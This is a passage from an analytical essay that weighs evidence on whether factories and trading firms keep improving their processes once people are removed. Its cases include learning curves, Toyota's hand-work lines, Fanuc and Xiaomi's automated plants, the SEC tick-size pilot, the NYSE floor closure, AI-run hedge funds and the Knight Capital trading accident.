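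The B-17 also shows how a learning curve can fit well and still be the wrong explanation. Over the 40 months for which Boeing reported data, labour hours fell by about 28% with each doubling of cumulative output. But when Boeing cut production in late 1944, hours per airframe rose again, reaching 21,357 in December. Cumulative output was still growing, so hours should have kept falling if the learning curve were the right explanation.

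Mishina got a better fit by replacing cumulative output with the highest monthly output the plant had yet achieved, and allowing for the current production rate and capital per worker. In this account, Boeing learned when it had to reorganise to build more planes than ever before, and learned little from repeating what it could already do. If the same is true elsewhere, a factory with steady output might improve slowly however many people it employed. But the evidence comes from one plant, and the cutback came while it was converting to a newer bomber, which may have disrupted the work.

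In most factories the alternatives are even harder to separate. Cumulative output and monthly output usually rise together, so researchers can't use statistics alone to separate the effects of practice from the advantages of larger scale. Companies also buy equipment and pay for research while they are gaining experience. Levitt and colleagues warn that unrecorded investment can look like learning, citing Peter Thompson's 2001 study of the Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War. Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen (2000) attributed most cost reductions at a large chemicals producer to research and development on manufacturing processes.

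This weakens Hirschmann's argument from his slopes. Machine-heavy work may improve more slowly because it has fewer people, or because it has less room for cheap improvements or receives less investment once the equipment is in place. Hirschmann himself listed better technology, capital, management and education among the causes of rising productivity across whole industries, though he was willing to call the combined result learning.

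The Horndal steelworks in Sweden is a rare case in which investment explains little of the rise in productivity. For 15 years from the mid-1930s, its owners made only minor repairs and replaced broken equipment. Output per worker still rose by about 2% a year, or roughly 35% in total, according to Chicago Booth. Economists have credited this to learning by doing, and it supports the view that people can keep improving a process without new machines. The case does not show how fast an automated steelworks would have improved over the same years.

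At Willow Run in Michigan, Ford set out to build bombers with permanent steel dies, complex machine tools and moving conveyors, so much of the knowledge of how to build the aircraft was in the equipment before production began. Mishina argues that such a plant goes through a period of adjustment that looks like learning, then stops improving once it reaches the output it was designed for. This was not tested at Willow Run, because the war ended before the plant reached its peak capacity. The refinery units also had a design capacity, but engineers kept finding ways to exceed it.

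### Flexible machines and suggestion boxes

A 1986 comparison by Jaikumar suggests that the amount of automation does not determine how well a factory can develop, because similar equipment gave very different results in American and Japanese companies. It covered flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of computer-controlled machine tools that can switch between different parts. *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies* (Adler, 1991) reports that American systems typically made 10 kinds of part and Japanese ones 93. American companies took two and a half to three years and 25,000 hours of work to get a system running, while Japanese companies took 15 to 21 months and 6,000 hours.

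Adler thought American management was part of the reason. Managers used to discourage or prohibit changes to equipment once they had installed it, and the designers of most automated systems expected users to adapt to the machine. He argued that people can't keep improving a tool without a mental picture of how it works inside, because they can't tell whether an unexpected result comes from a malfunction or from their own procedure.

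The comparison is weak evidence about factories without people, since both countries' systems had staff. The number of parts also measures how widely companies used their machines, which is different from how fast they were improving. Some American companies may have wanted large quantities of a few parts, so making only 10 kinds was reasonable. The faster installation is stronger evidence, because no company wants to spend an extra 19,000 hours getting a machine to work, but it too could reflect differences in the systems' complexity or the supply of engineers.

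Adler also cites a much larger gap, reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1989. Japanese employees made 2,472 suggestions per 100 eligible workers and American employees made 13, a ratio of 190 to 1. The difference in participation was far smaller, with two in three Japanese employees submitting suggestions compared with 8% of American workers. If the figures all refer to the same year, the average Japanese participant submitted about 37 suggestions and the average American participant between one and two.

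A gap of that size probably depends partly on what counted as a suggestion and how hard employers pushed workers to make them. Thirty-seven minor suggestions may be worth less than one redesigned fixture. Even in the United States, where workers supposedly made few suggestions, Boeing's B-17 plant collected 12,493 in 1944, when it had around 17,000 direct workers. It used 2,380 of them, or 19%. The counts show that employers can get very different amounts of advice from their workers, which matters if automation would remove that advice. Calculating a rate of improvement would require knowing how many suggestions each factory adopted and how much they saved.

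### Firms that bought robots

*The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), an interview study, contains the most direct statement of Toyota's view from outside the company. One interviewee said that "improvement in the factories stops with lights out factories", meaning factories that normally run with no workers present. The interviewee's reason was that line workers are always telling the company how to make its processes better. This is one person's expectation, and few of the interviewees can have watched such a factory stop improving, since almost all of them doubted that lights-out factories would be possible in the near future.

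Recent statistics on robot adoption cover thousands of firms, but most of those firms kept their workers. Acemoglu et al. (2025) report that in most firm-level studies, companies that adopted robots had faster productivity growth and expanded employment. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) found that firms in Germany bought robots when they had trouble finding workers, and employed more people afterwards. Robots made up less than 0.3% of total spending on equipment. A company that installs a welding robot and hires more staff may well have more people who can improve how the work is done.

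Growing firms are also more likely to buy robots. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, tried to remove this effect from French data for 1994–2013. Rising demand led firms both to import robots and to hire, which made robots appear to increase employment. When the researchers isolated the effect of exposure to automation, they found that it reduced jobs and raised labour productivity. This is closer to the case of removing people from a workflow, but the rise in productivity may be a single jump. To measure the rate of improvement, researchers would have to follow firms after the jump and see whether their processes kept getting better.

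In *Robot adoption and product innovation*, Antonioli, Marzucchi and colleagues (2024) followed firms for years after they adopted robots, though they looked at new products. Their data came from a survey of 3,201 Spanish manufacturers between 1991 and 2016, divided into periods of mostly four years. They compared firms before and after their first robots with firms that had none. Adopters became about 5 percentage points less likely to launch a new product in the period of adoption, 8 points in the next and 14 points in the one after that. The decline was clearest among large, established firms outside high-tech industries.

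Antonioli and colleagues suggest that as an industry matures, its larger firms gain more from making existing products cheaply than from launching new ones, and that robots suit this strategy. This explanation has little to do with losing workers' ideas. Robots are themselves a process innovation for the firms that use them, so a company might launch fewer products because it was working harder on its processes. The survey analysis doesn't show whether those processes kept improving once the robots were running.

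The size of the decline is uncertain too. Product launches were unusually common just before adoption, so part of the initial drop may be a return to normal. A second method, which predicted a firm's robot adoption from the number of robots in its export markets, gave an estimated decline of 60 percentage points. That estimate is hard to believe because firms that adopted robots at some point launched new products in only 28% of the periods studied. Antonioli and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Alguacil and others that used the same Spanish survey and found a weak positive effect on product innovation. They argue that this study did not track effects over time or properly control for research spending.

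Evidence from China also suggests that automation does not stop improvement. ITIF (2023), an American technology policy institute, summarises a study by Lei Wang, Yahong Zhou and Benjamin Chiao that found a strong positive relationship between robot adoption and patents among Chinese manufacturers in 2003–2013. However, firms that are good at research may simply be in industries that use more robots. Patents are also a poor record of kaizen, because small improvements such as finding a better place to keep the tools are rarely patented.

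## Field studies and company histories from factories

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) traces the problems that came up when factories started using two new machines. It is one of the few detailed records of who notices faults in a factory and who works out their causes.

### Two new machines and 27 problems

A large computer manufacturer had built the machines to automate attaching integrated circuits to circuit boards in its own factories. Each board first received tiny dots of solder paste, one for every metal leg of the circuits to be attached. One machine, the profiler, scanned these dots with a laser to check their position, amount and shape. The other, the placer, used a robot arm with a camera to set each circuit down with its legs on the dots. When the study began, the first profiler had been in service for 18 months and the first placer for two years.

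In that time, factory staff encountered 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose causes were later found. Five were known before the machines arrived. The other 22 surprised both the designers and the users, and factory staff were the first to notice all of them.

In one case, the placer's camera had to find metal patterns on the surface of each board. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, and the engineers who investigated found that it failed on light yellow boards. The sample boards that the factory had sent them during development happened to be green. Factory staff knew that the colour varied, but the designers never asked about it, and the staff didn't know that it would matter to them.

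Another problem arose some months after the profiler went into service. Engineers working on a different part of the process made the plastic film on top of the boards slightly thinner so that flux would go on more evenly. The profiler located the top of a board by reflecting a laser off it. With the thinner film, more of the light passed through and bounced off metal inside the board, and the measurements suddenly became unreliable.

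For each of the 22 surprises, von Hippel and Tyre asked where the information that could have prevented it was while the designers were at work:

| Where the information was | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the designers | 5 | Some boards were yellow |
| Known to the designers, who did not use it | 10 | Solder paste forms firm little mounds |
| Created later by the machine's users | 5 | Operators wanted an easier way to shift parts |
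| Created later by other staff | 2 | Engineers thinned the film |

In the largest group, the designers already had the information. They knew, for example, that the factory used solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because solder would have required them to comply with rules on hazardous materials. On real boards, when a component's leg landed on the side of a mound of paste, it slid off and the component moved out of place.

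Giving designers more information would not have been enough. A circuit board has many properties, such as colour, weight, stiffness and chemical composition, and almost any of them could matter. Colour became relevant only when the designers chose a camera, and yellow mattered only because of the particular camera and lighting they chose. Running the machine in the factory shows which property matters because the machine visibly fails. Most of the mismatches present from the start showed up within a month, while improvements based on users' experience came later.

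### What a sensor could have caught

The selection of cases partly guaranteed that factory staff had noticed all 22 surprises, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seems for Toyota's claim that improvement needs people. Tyre and von Hippel (1997) explain in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* that the sample consists of changes made in response to problems that users recognised. It therefore could not include a problem that nobody noticed or one that a program found and fixed by itself.

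Many of the symptoms were also obvious. A camera that can't find its pattern can trigger an alarm, and an automatic inspection at the end of the line could detect a slipped component. The thinner film is a harder case because the machine that went wrong was a sensor. A program that adjusted the solder paste to suit the profiler's readings might have spoiled good boards. Comparing the readings with those of a different kind of instrument would have exposed the error, but someone would have had to think of installing one.

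An alarm would have helped least in the five cases where users had come to want something new. Whenever the factory started on a new board design, operators typed in the coordinates of every part. Everyone had assumed that they would correct a position by retyping its coordinates. But they had to make corrections very often, and they discovered that a "move it over" command several layers down in a menu was quicker. They asked the designers to make it easier to reach. The machine was doing what its specification required, so an alarm would have had no failure to detect. This is closer to Argyris's double-loop learning, since the operators had changed their view of what the machine ought to do.

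However, this improvement was needed only because people were typing in the corrections. A program that adjusted the coordinates itself would not have needed a more convenient menu. It is unclear whether the same is true of the other four cases, so the study provides at most five examples of improvements that an unstaffed line would have missed because no one was there to want them.

Users noticed the problems, but engineers usually found the causes. In one case, users complained that the placer was drifting out of position. The engineer, working from their descriptions over the phone, suspected that they were programming it incorrectly. When he went to the factory, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. Anyone in the factory could have seen the screws, but the users were watching the quality of the parts, and only the engineer knew how the machine was supposed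 to look. This case counts against the view of Ted Holman, the NUMMI team leader, that only the person doing a job sees the details that matter.

However, engineers understood only 2 of the 27 problems without looking at the machine. Another engineer traveled between the factory and her laboratory seven times, driving two or three hours each time, before she traced a fault to a worn coupling. Tyre and von Hippel counted 61 such visits to a factory or laboratory. In 53 of them, the engineer mainly needed to observe or test something physical, and conversation with colleagues played little part.

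A company could therefore replace a monitor whose report amounts to "it's not placing right" more easily than an engineer who can walk around the factory and recognise whatever looks wrong. No program could do the engineer's job in the 1990s. The study can't show whether a mobile camera and a modern AI model could do it now, but it suggests they would need access to the whole machine and its surroundings, and detailed expectations about both.

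### Toyota's hand-work lines

Toyota has tried to preserve this kind of expertise by having people do work that its machines normally do. A 2014 Bloomberg report in the NZ Herald described a programme under Mitsuru Kawai, who had spent about 50 years at the company. Over three years, Toyota had set up about 100 workspaces for manual work in its Japanese factories. At the Honsha plant, workers twisted and hammered metal into crankshafts, then used what they had learned to reprogram the machines. Kawai explained that "you have to have the knowledge and the skills to teach the machine".

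According to the report, Honsha eliminated about 10% of the material-related waste in making crankshafts and shortened the production line by 96% in three years. Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who has written several books about Toyota, visited the plant in 2013 and described two other exercises in Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes*. In one, staff met every week to draw by hand what was happening inside an automated machine, to find the sources of defects. A year later, annual defects had fallen from 2,004 to almost none. In the other, Kawai stopped an automated process and had highly skilled workers do it by hand, which gave them ideas for improving the machine when they rebuilt it.

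All these figures seem to come from Toyota, and none has a comparison line where people did no hand work. Toyota might have shortened this line anyway, because the 2008 recession had left it with high fixed costs and it wanted shorter, simpler lines that could make several products. *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota* says that the hand-work line took up 50% less floor space after three years. That is much less than 96%, though the two figures may describe different lines.

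Liker also reports that Kawai's task was to raise productivity by 2% every month for 50 years. That figure can only be a target, because compounded over 600 months it would multiply productivity by about 145,000.

The drawing exercise is the most interesting of these cases for understanding who improves an automated process. The machines kept doing the work, and by Liker's account the change was that people began studying them. The size of the effect is hard to judge without knowing how many parts the plant made each year or what else it repaired.

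The hand-work programme is also small compared with Toyota's automation. At the company's Motomachi plant, 760 robots took part in 96% of the production process. Toyota appears to keep some manual work largely to train improvers, much like the routine work that Gan and Gan's model organisation sets aside for practice. Kaizen can also remove operators. Before Toyota moved an old forging and assembly line from Brazil to Honsha, repeated improvements had cut the number of people in a cell from ten to one. Kawai said he would gladly install a flawless machine if anyone invented one, but that no machine stays stable forever.

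MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, offer evidence from outside Toyota. They compared 62 car assembly plants around the world. Lean plants kept small stocks, trained their workers broadly and involved them in solving problems, which in Japanese plants included improving the equipment, or "giving wisdom to the machine". Mass-production plants kept larger stocks and gave people narrower jobs. The averages were:

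| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated, mass production | 41 | 104 |
| Less automated, lean | 35 | 73 |
| More automated, mass production | 30 | 79 |
| More automated, lean | 22 | 49 |

In MacDuffie and Krafcik's averages, the more automated plants needed 11 fewer hours per car than the less automated ones under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production. They also had 25 fewer defects under mass production and 24 fewer under lean production. Automation and lean methods were both associated with better results, but the benefit of each seems to have depended little on the other. The averages therefore support a weaker claim than MacDuffie and Krafcik's conclusion that a plant needs lean production to use a high level of automation effectively. The less automated lean group also had very few plants.

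The comparison used data from a single point in time for each plant, so it measures how well the plants performed, not how fast they were improving. Plants counted as "more automated" if machines did more than about 24% of the production steps, so even those plants had many workers.

### General Motors and Tesla

General Motors is the usual example of a company that automated too much. In the 1980s its chief executive, Roger Smith, began an investment programme that would cost $40–45 billion, most of it for factory automation. According to Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, some plants ran at half their capacity because of computer glitches, and by 1986 GM had the highest costs in the industry. Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan found that productivity in GM's plants, already lower than Toyota's, declined further between 1984 and 1991.

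The case study's comparison of cars made per employee overstates how far GM trailed Toyota in productivity. In 1986, GM made 11.7 cars per employee and Toyota made 57.7. But GM's own factories made over two-thirds of the parts in its cars, so many of its employees were doing work that Toyota left to suppliers.

GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, according to University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) repeats an analyst's account of robots that painted each other and lines that stood still for hours while technicians debugged the software. Computers monitored the equipment, but according to another University of Texas page, they generated more data than workers had time to read, so nobody adjusted the robots in time. Even with both sensors and people, the plant failed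 to notice anomalies, which is the first step of improvement.

Between 1986 and 1991, employees at the Hamtramck plant cut discrepancies per vehicle by 73% and raised productivity by 65%. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, said that removing unproven and misapplied technology had helped, but he gave most of the credit to employee involvement. For example, when assemblers got an early look at two new Cadillac models, the plant made almost 300 modifications to the designs.

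These figures come from a profile of an award winner, and 1986 was an easy year to improve on. A 73% reduction over five years averages about 23% a year. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied achieved a similar total reduction in defects in eight weeks, though the two plants may have counted different things.

GM's automation worked badly from the start, and GM never really removed the people. Robert Lutz, who had been a senior executive at GM, Ford and Chrysler, said that GM had replaced hourly workers with technicians who cost much more. So GM's difficulties don't show that an automated process stops improving. They better support Toyota's advice to get a process working well before automating it. Charles McElyea, a factory automation engineer, said that without a prepared workforce "all you can do is to automate confusion".

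Tesla's retreat from automation in 2018 was narrower than its reputation suggests. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake and that "Humans are underrated" (quoted in an LSE article on the history of automation). In a letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) wrote that it had put "too much automation too quickly" into parts of its battery module line, part of its material-moving system, and two steps of final assembly. It had temporarily replaced some of this automation with manual or semi-automated work, but still intended to fully automate the parts it had scaled back. It described the rest of its automation, including body welding, as very successful.

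Production kept rising throughout. In its best week before a shutdown in mid-April, Tesla made 4,294 cars, including 2,270 of the new Model 3. According to the next quarter's letter from Tesla (2018), it made roughly 7,000 in the last week of June, up 63% in less than three months. Bringing people back can't explain all of the gain, because Tesla was also improving its original lines and removing other bottlenecks. *Tesla Model 3 Production Temporarily Suspended for a Second Time* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that the April shutdown itself was meant to "improve automation".

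Where Tesla scaled back automation, the automated processes had not reached the output the company needed, and it didn't want to wait until they did. That may have been sensible even if the machines were getting better every week. Tesla's engineers were also working on the lines the whole time, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened without people improving them.

### Factories that run largely without people

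Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers* reports that in 2026 General Motors installed about 50 new robot arms at its Hamtramck site, now called Factory Zero, while 1,300 workers remained out of work. The arms came from Fanuc, a Japanese company known for having robots build robots in the dark. One of its American vice presidents told Design World that the company also turns off the air conditioning and heat.

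Fanuc began running machine tools unattended at night in 1980, and in 2002 it introduced robot cells that could work for 30 days without anyone present, according to its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). Its *Introduction of Factories* says that the machining factories can run unattended for long periods, including nights and weekends, but that in several other factories workers and robots assemble heavy parts together.

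The best evidence about improvement comes from the factory where Fanuc makes metal cabinets for its robot controllers. Robots there do all the cutting, bending, welding and painting. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes how the factory developed:

- The first building opened in 2000. Parts did not move through it efficiently, and it had too many minor stoppages.
- The second opened in 2011 with a new layout, better use of buffers to reduce waiting, and robots with built-in vision.
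- The third opened in 2016 with 25% more capacity and added inspections of bends and welds.
- In 2022 Fanuc reopened the first building after analysing the bottlenecks in its existing factory. It had 40% more capacity than the third.

If the 25% is relative to the second building, capacity per building rose by 75% between 2011 and 2022, or about 5% a year. Some of the last increase came from adding cutting machines, so productivity rose by less. Even so, this highly automated process has kept improving for two decades, which is evidence against the idea that improvement ends when the operators leave.

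The Fanuc case is less of a problem for the claim that improvement needs people somewhere. Fanuc doesn't say who made each change, but redesigning a layout and rebuilding a factory were almost certainly jobs for its engineers. The case resembles the oil refineries Hirschmann described, where few people ran the equipment but specialists kept looking for the next bottleneck.

The improvements that Fanuc describes also came in large steps, 5 to 11 years apart. Fanuc doesn't say whether any building improved between those steps. If none did, the factory would fit Mishina's prediction for Willow Run, that improvement would stop at the designed output, except that Fanuc kept designing new plants. A factory with kaizen might have made small gains every year. Monthly output figures for the first building would help show whether it improved between steps.

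A newer Fanuc factory, which makes motor parts, has automated even lathe setup. Fanuc's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* says that software displays the state of all the equipment so that "analysis can be conducted" to increase the machines' running time. It doesn't specify whether a person or a program does the analysis. The company also improved the ventilation to make the building safe for people, which suggests that they still spend a good deal of time there.

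In 2024 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi said that the manufacturing software in its Beijing smartphone factory could diagnose equipment problems, improve the production process and "evolve by itself". New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported that no humans worked on the production lines, although a video showed a few in a control room. If all this were true, the factory would be a closed loop and a counterexample to Toyota's claim.

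Journalists who later visited the factory reported that it was not fully automated. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reported an automation rate of 81%, and said that the software monitored efficiency, quality and anomalies, balanced the lines and reordered materials. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) described about 220 workers who oversaw a 310-metre production line, inspected phones and stepped in when something abnormal happened. The 81% figure is compatible with Xiaomi's statement that all the "key processes" are automated, but not with a factory that has no people on its lines.

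Most of the functions Chiang lists are single-loop learning. Neither visitor describes the software discovering a kind of defect nobody had defined, or changing the process in a way nobody had planned. The software may do either, but a press tour is unlikely to reveal it. A log of process changes showing who or what proposed each one would be much better evidence than the company's description.

The published figures don't show a rate of improvement either. In 2024 the factory was supposed to make a phone about every three seconds, and by late 2025 it was making one every six. The two figures probably count different things, so they don't establish that output halved. Zhakiyanova gives an annual output of more than 10 million phones and an hourly rate of about 600, but at that rate the factory would make only 5.3 million a year even if it never stopped. Xiaomi also told Chiang that 99% of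 its phones passed, compared with an industry standard of 98%. This is the company's own measure, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

Xiaomi has since opened an air-conditioner factory in Wuhan that needs very few workers or engineers, according to All About Industries. A central computer analyses the robots' data in real time to make rapid corrections. The factory started up in late 2025 on the same manufacturing software as the Beijing plant. Jiemian's *Xiaomi's Wuhan smart appliance factory begins production after 14-month build* reported that large-scale production would begin the following year. Early gains would be hard to interpret, because new factories usually improve quickly whoever is running them. A better test would be whether the factory's defect rate is still falling after several years, and whether it can switch to a new model without bringing in a team of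 engineers.

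## Natural experiments, fund records and an accident in automated trading

A factory that stops improving can often sell the same product for years, but a trading firm usually can't keep profiting from the same strategy. Its programs search prices, company accounts and other data for patterns that predict price movements, then buy or sell, often within a fraction of a second. Suppose a program finds that certain shares tend to rise in the week after good news. It buys on the day of the news, as do others who have found the pattern, until the whole rise happens that day and there is no profit left to make. A firm therefore has to keep finding new patterns to maintain its profits.

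David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how much patterns that predict returns weaken after academics publish them. In an early draft, reported by Fortune (2012), 82 predictors from 68 papers lost about 35% of their strength after publication. McLean attributed this to investors reading the papers and trading on them. The final version, from 2016, covered 97 predictors and put the fall in returns at 58%. But returns were already 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, when few investors could have read about the patterns. Nearly half of the decline may therefore come from patterns that were partly luck.

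This fading makes trading a useful test of Toyota's claim. A trading firm's profits probably fall when improvement stops, whereas a car plant's output doesn't. So a firm that stays profitable for many years is probably still improving its programs, and the question is whether that improvement requires people.

### A trial that slowed the algorithms

In October 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began a two-year experiment with the tick size, the smallest step by which a quoted price can change. It raised the tick from one cent to five for 1,200 randomly chosen stocks and left it at one cent for about 1,400 others. All the stocks were in companies worth $3 billion or less.

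A larger tick reduces the advantage of fast trading programs. A program often gets ahead of other buyers by bidding slightly more than they do, and doing so now cost at least five cents a share instead of one. Quotes also change less often, so there is less to gain from reacting first. In *Tick Size Tolls*, Lee and Watts (2018) found that algorithmic trading in the treated stocks fell by about 11%. That is the average of four indirect measures, which changed by 4% to 19%, so the programs were still very active in these stocks.

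Lee and Watts wanted to know whether investors would then do more research on the companies. *The Fast and the Incurious* (Andrews, 2021) explains why they might. A large fund that has studied a company and wants to buy its shares has to split the purchase into many small orders. Trading programs detect the first few orders and buy ahead of the rest, which raises the price the fund pays. The traders using these programs profit from the fund's research without doing any, so the fund has less reason to do it next time.

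The study looked at the period before companies announced their quarterly earnings:

| Measure | Change in treated stocks |
|---|---|
| Views of the company's filings on the SEC's website | Up 1–4% |
| How closely the share price followed the whole market | Down about 4% |
| Share of the month's price movement that came around the announcement | Down 4–5%, at the edge of statistical significance |
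| How well earlier price movements anticipated the earnings news | Improved |

All four changes suggest that investors knew more about the companies beforehand. Prices also moved about 7% less when the earnings came out, probably because they already reflected more of the news. If the market had instead been slower to react, prices should have drifted more over the following weeks, but Lee and Watts found no extra drift.

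The effects were small. Searches for the filings rose by about four page views per company over 20 trading days, though Andrews writes that they "surged". Lee and Watts point out that investors have many other sources, so page views capture only part of their research.

Besides holding back algorithms, the larger tick widened the gap between buying and selling prices by about 0.24% of the share price and reduced trading volume by about 18%. Other studies of the pilot found that trading became cheaper for institutions and more expensive for small investors. A large fund might therefore have done more research because its trades cost less, even if every algorithm had stayed.

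The pilot is relevant to learning because it concerns how much new information enters the market. It raises the possibility, absent from the factory cases, that machines can slow learning without replacing anyone. If machines take most of the profit from what people discover, fewer people will look for new information. But this incentive problem would equally discourage a fund that used AI agents to do its research. The page-view figures could not have shown research by AI agents, because Lee and Watts excluded downloads by robots. The pilot also provides little evidence about how trading firms improve their own programs.

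### Two months without a trading floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is a more direct case of people leaving a workflow. Most of its trading was already electronic, but brokers and other traders still worked on its floor. After several people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19, its parent company closed the floor, and trading went fully electronic on 23 March 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), the floor reopened on 26 May with a limited number of traders.

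The closure is a natural experiment because the exchange did not close the floor for working badly. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared stocks that lost their floor traders with stocks that already traded without them, before and after the closure. All shares were volatile in March 2020, but a shock that hit both groups equally would cancel out of the comparison. The affected stocks ended up with wider gaps between buying and selling prices, and with larger pricing errors, which are temporary departures of a share's price from its underlying value. University at Buffalo (2023) reports that pricing errors rose by 2–6%.

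Roesch offered two explanations, that the floor passes on information in a way that electronic trading cannot, and that clients can give a broker some freedom to decide when and how to trade. The researchers also used two partial reopenings, which brought back different parts of the floor's activity, to investigate the cause.

The exchange's own study, published during the closure, found that floor traders save investors millions of dollars a day, especially around the market's close. The exchange had an interest in that result because its floor distinguishes it from competitors. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported that the closure had not significantly reduced the exchange's market share, so the harm was apparently too small, or too hard to see, to drive customers away.

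Removing the floor traders made the market slightly worse at once, but the study does not establish whether it then improved more slowly. The people who left were mainly operators, while the programmers who improve trading software could keep working. Two months gave those programmers little time to adapt the software to a market without a floor. If the gap between the two groups of stocks had narrowed over several years, it would have suggested that the software could eventually do what the brokers had done.

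### How funds adapt when conditions change

Fund records cover much longer periods. In 2017, Campbell Harvey and three colleagues compared hedge funds that traded by fixed rules with funds whose managers made the decisions, using returns from 1996 to 2014. After they adjusted for risk, the rule-based funds did about as well as the manager-run funds. Harvey's colleagues worked at Man Group, a British investment company that runs many rule-based funds, so they had a stake in the answer.

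Nineteen years is long enough for many patterns to fade, so the rule-based funds had presumably been replacing their rules, and their own researchers did that work. The comparison suggests that a fund doesn't need people to operate it, but leaves open whether it needs them to improve its rules.

Simona Abis studied how American share funds behaved in different economic conditions. Funds with human managers tended to focus on choosing individual stocks when the economy was growing and on timing the market during recessions. Quantitative funds, which relied on computer models, could process more information but were less flexible. They kept choosing stocks throughout and did relatively worse in recessions.

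This resembles Wang's simulation, in which an organisation with too much memory kept using a workflow after conditions had changed. It gives Toyota's view some support, since the managers changed strategies and the models mostly did not. But the data ran from 1999 to 2015 and included only two American recessions. The models were also much less capable than current AI systems, and a firm could have programmed one to switch strategies in a recession if it had thought to.

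Bridgewater, an American hedge fund company that manages about $102 billion, now runs a fund in which AI makes the investment decisions. Institutional Investor's *Behind Bridgewater’s Surge* describes the difference between this fund and the company's others. In the AI fund, "humans train the machine that determines the rules", while in the others AI helps people turn their own intuitions into rules. The returns of the AI fund and of Pure Alpha, the company's flagship, were:

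| Period | Pure Alpha | AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34% | 11% |
| January–June 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| January–September 2026 | 18.4% | 16.4% |

The 2026 figures come from Sen (2026), *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*, and Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds*. Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

In 2025, people seem to have done better than the AI in unfamiliar conditions. Sen attributes the flagship's gains in the first half of that year to traders who took advantage of uncertainty over tariffs. Part of the gap may reflect different amounts of risk. The 2025 figures are for versions of the funds with numbers in their names, 18 for the flagship and 15 for the AI fund, which appear to be their volatility targets. At the flagship's level of risk, the AI fund would have earned about 13%, still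 far less than the flagship's 34%.

But 2026 was also turbulent, with a war in Iran and a sharp fall in AI-related stocks in July, and the AI fund nearly kept up. Its average annual return since its launch in late 2023 rose from 11.3% to 13.2% in the three months to September, so one good quarter can change its record a lot. The same executive, Greg Jensen, oversees both funds, and people at Bridgewater continue to train the AI. We can therefore learn more from the comparison about who should set the rules than about whether a fund can improve without people.

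### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost it more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight agreed to the order as a settlement, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

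The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The NYSE was starting a new service for small investors that day, and Knight had written code to let its customers use it. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares a customer had received, and it never tested whether Power Peg still worked. Without that count, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

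In late July a technician copied the new code onto the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody checked it.

Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

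When the market opened, the eighth server started sending out orders and didn't stop when customers had received their shares. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but didn't own.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large volume of shares was building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. The monitoring program did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm when trading exceeded it, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to fix the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code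 from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

The accident counts against the claim that a process will catch and correct its errors as long as people are present. A program detected the anomaly an hour and a half before the market opened, but the people who received its messages missed the problem. When others saw the consequences, they could not quickly find the cause (the second step), and one of their attempts at the third step made things worse. The accident doesn't refute Toyota's claim that improvement needs people, because people can be necessary without being enough.

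It also suggests that Knight needed more of what Toyota calls jidoka, since the router had no procedure for stopping when it behaved abnormally. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which a simple program could have done. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down some of its strategies when losses passed a limit.

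An earlier accident had given Knight a chance to improve. In October 2011, one of its trading desks ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend and mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after each trade, and added the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not ask whether its other systems might also send mistaken orders. The people at Knight were doing what Argyris called single-loop learning.

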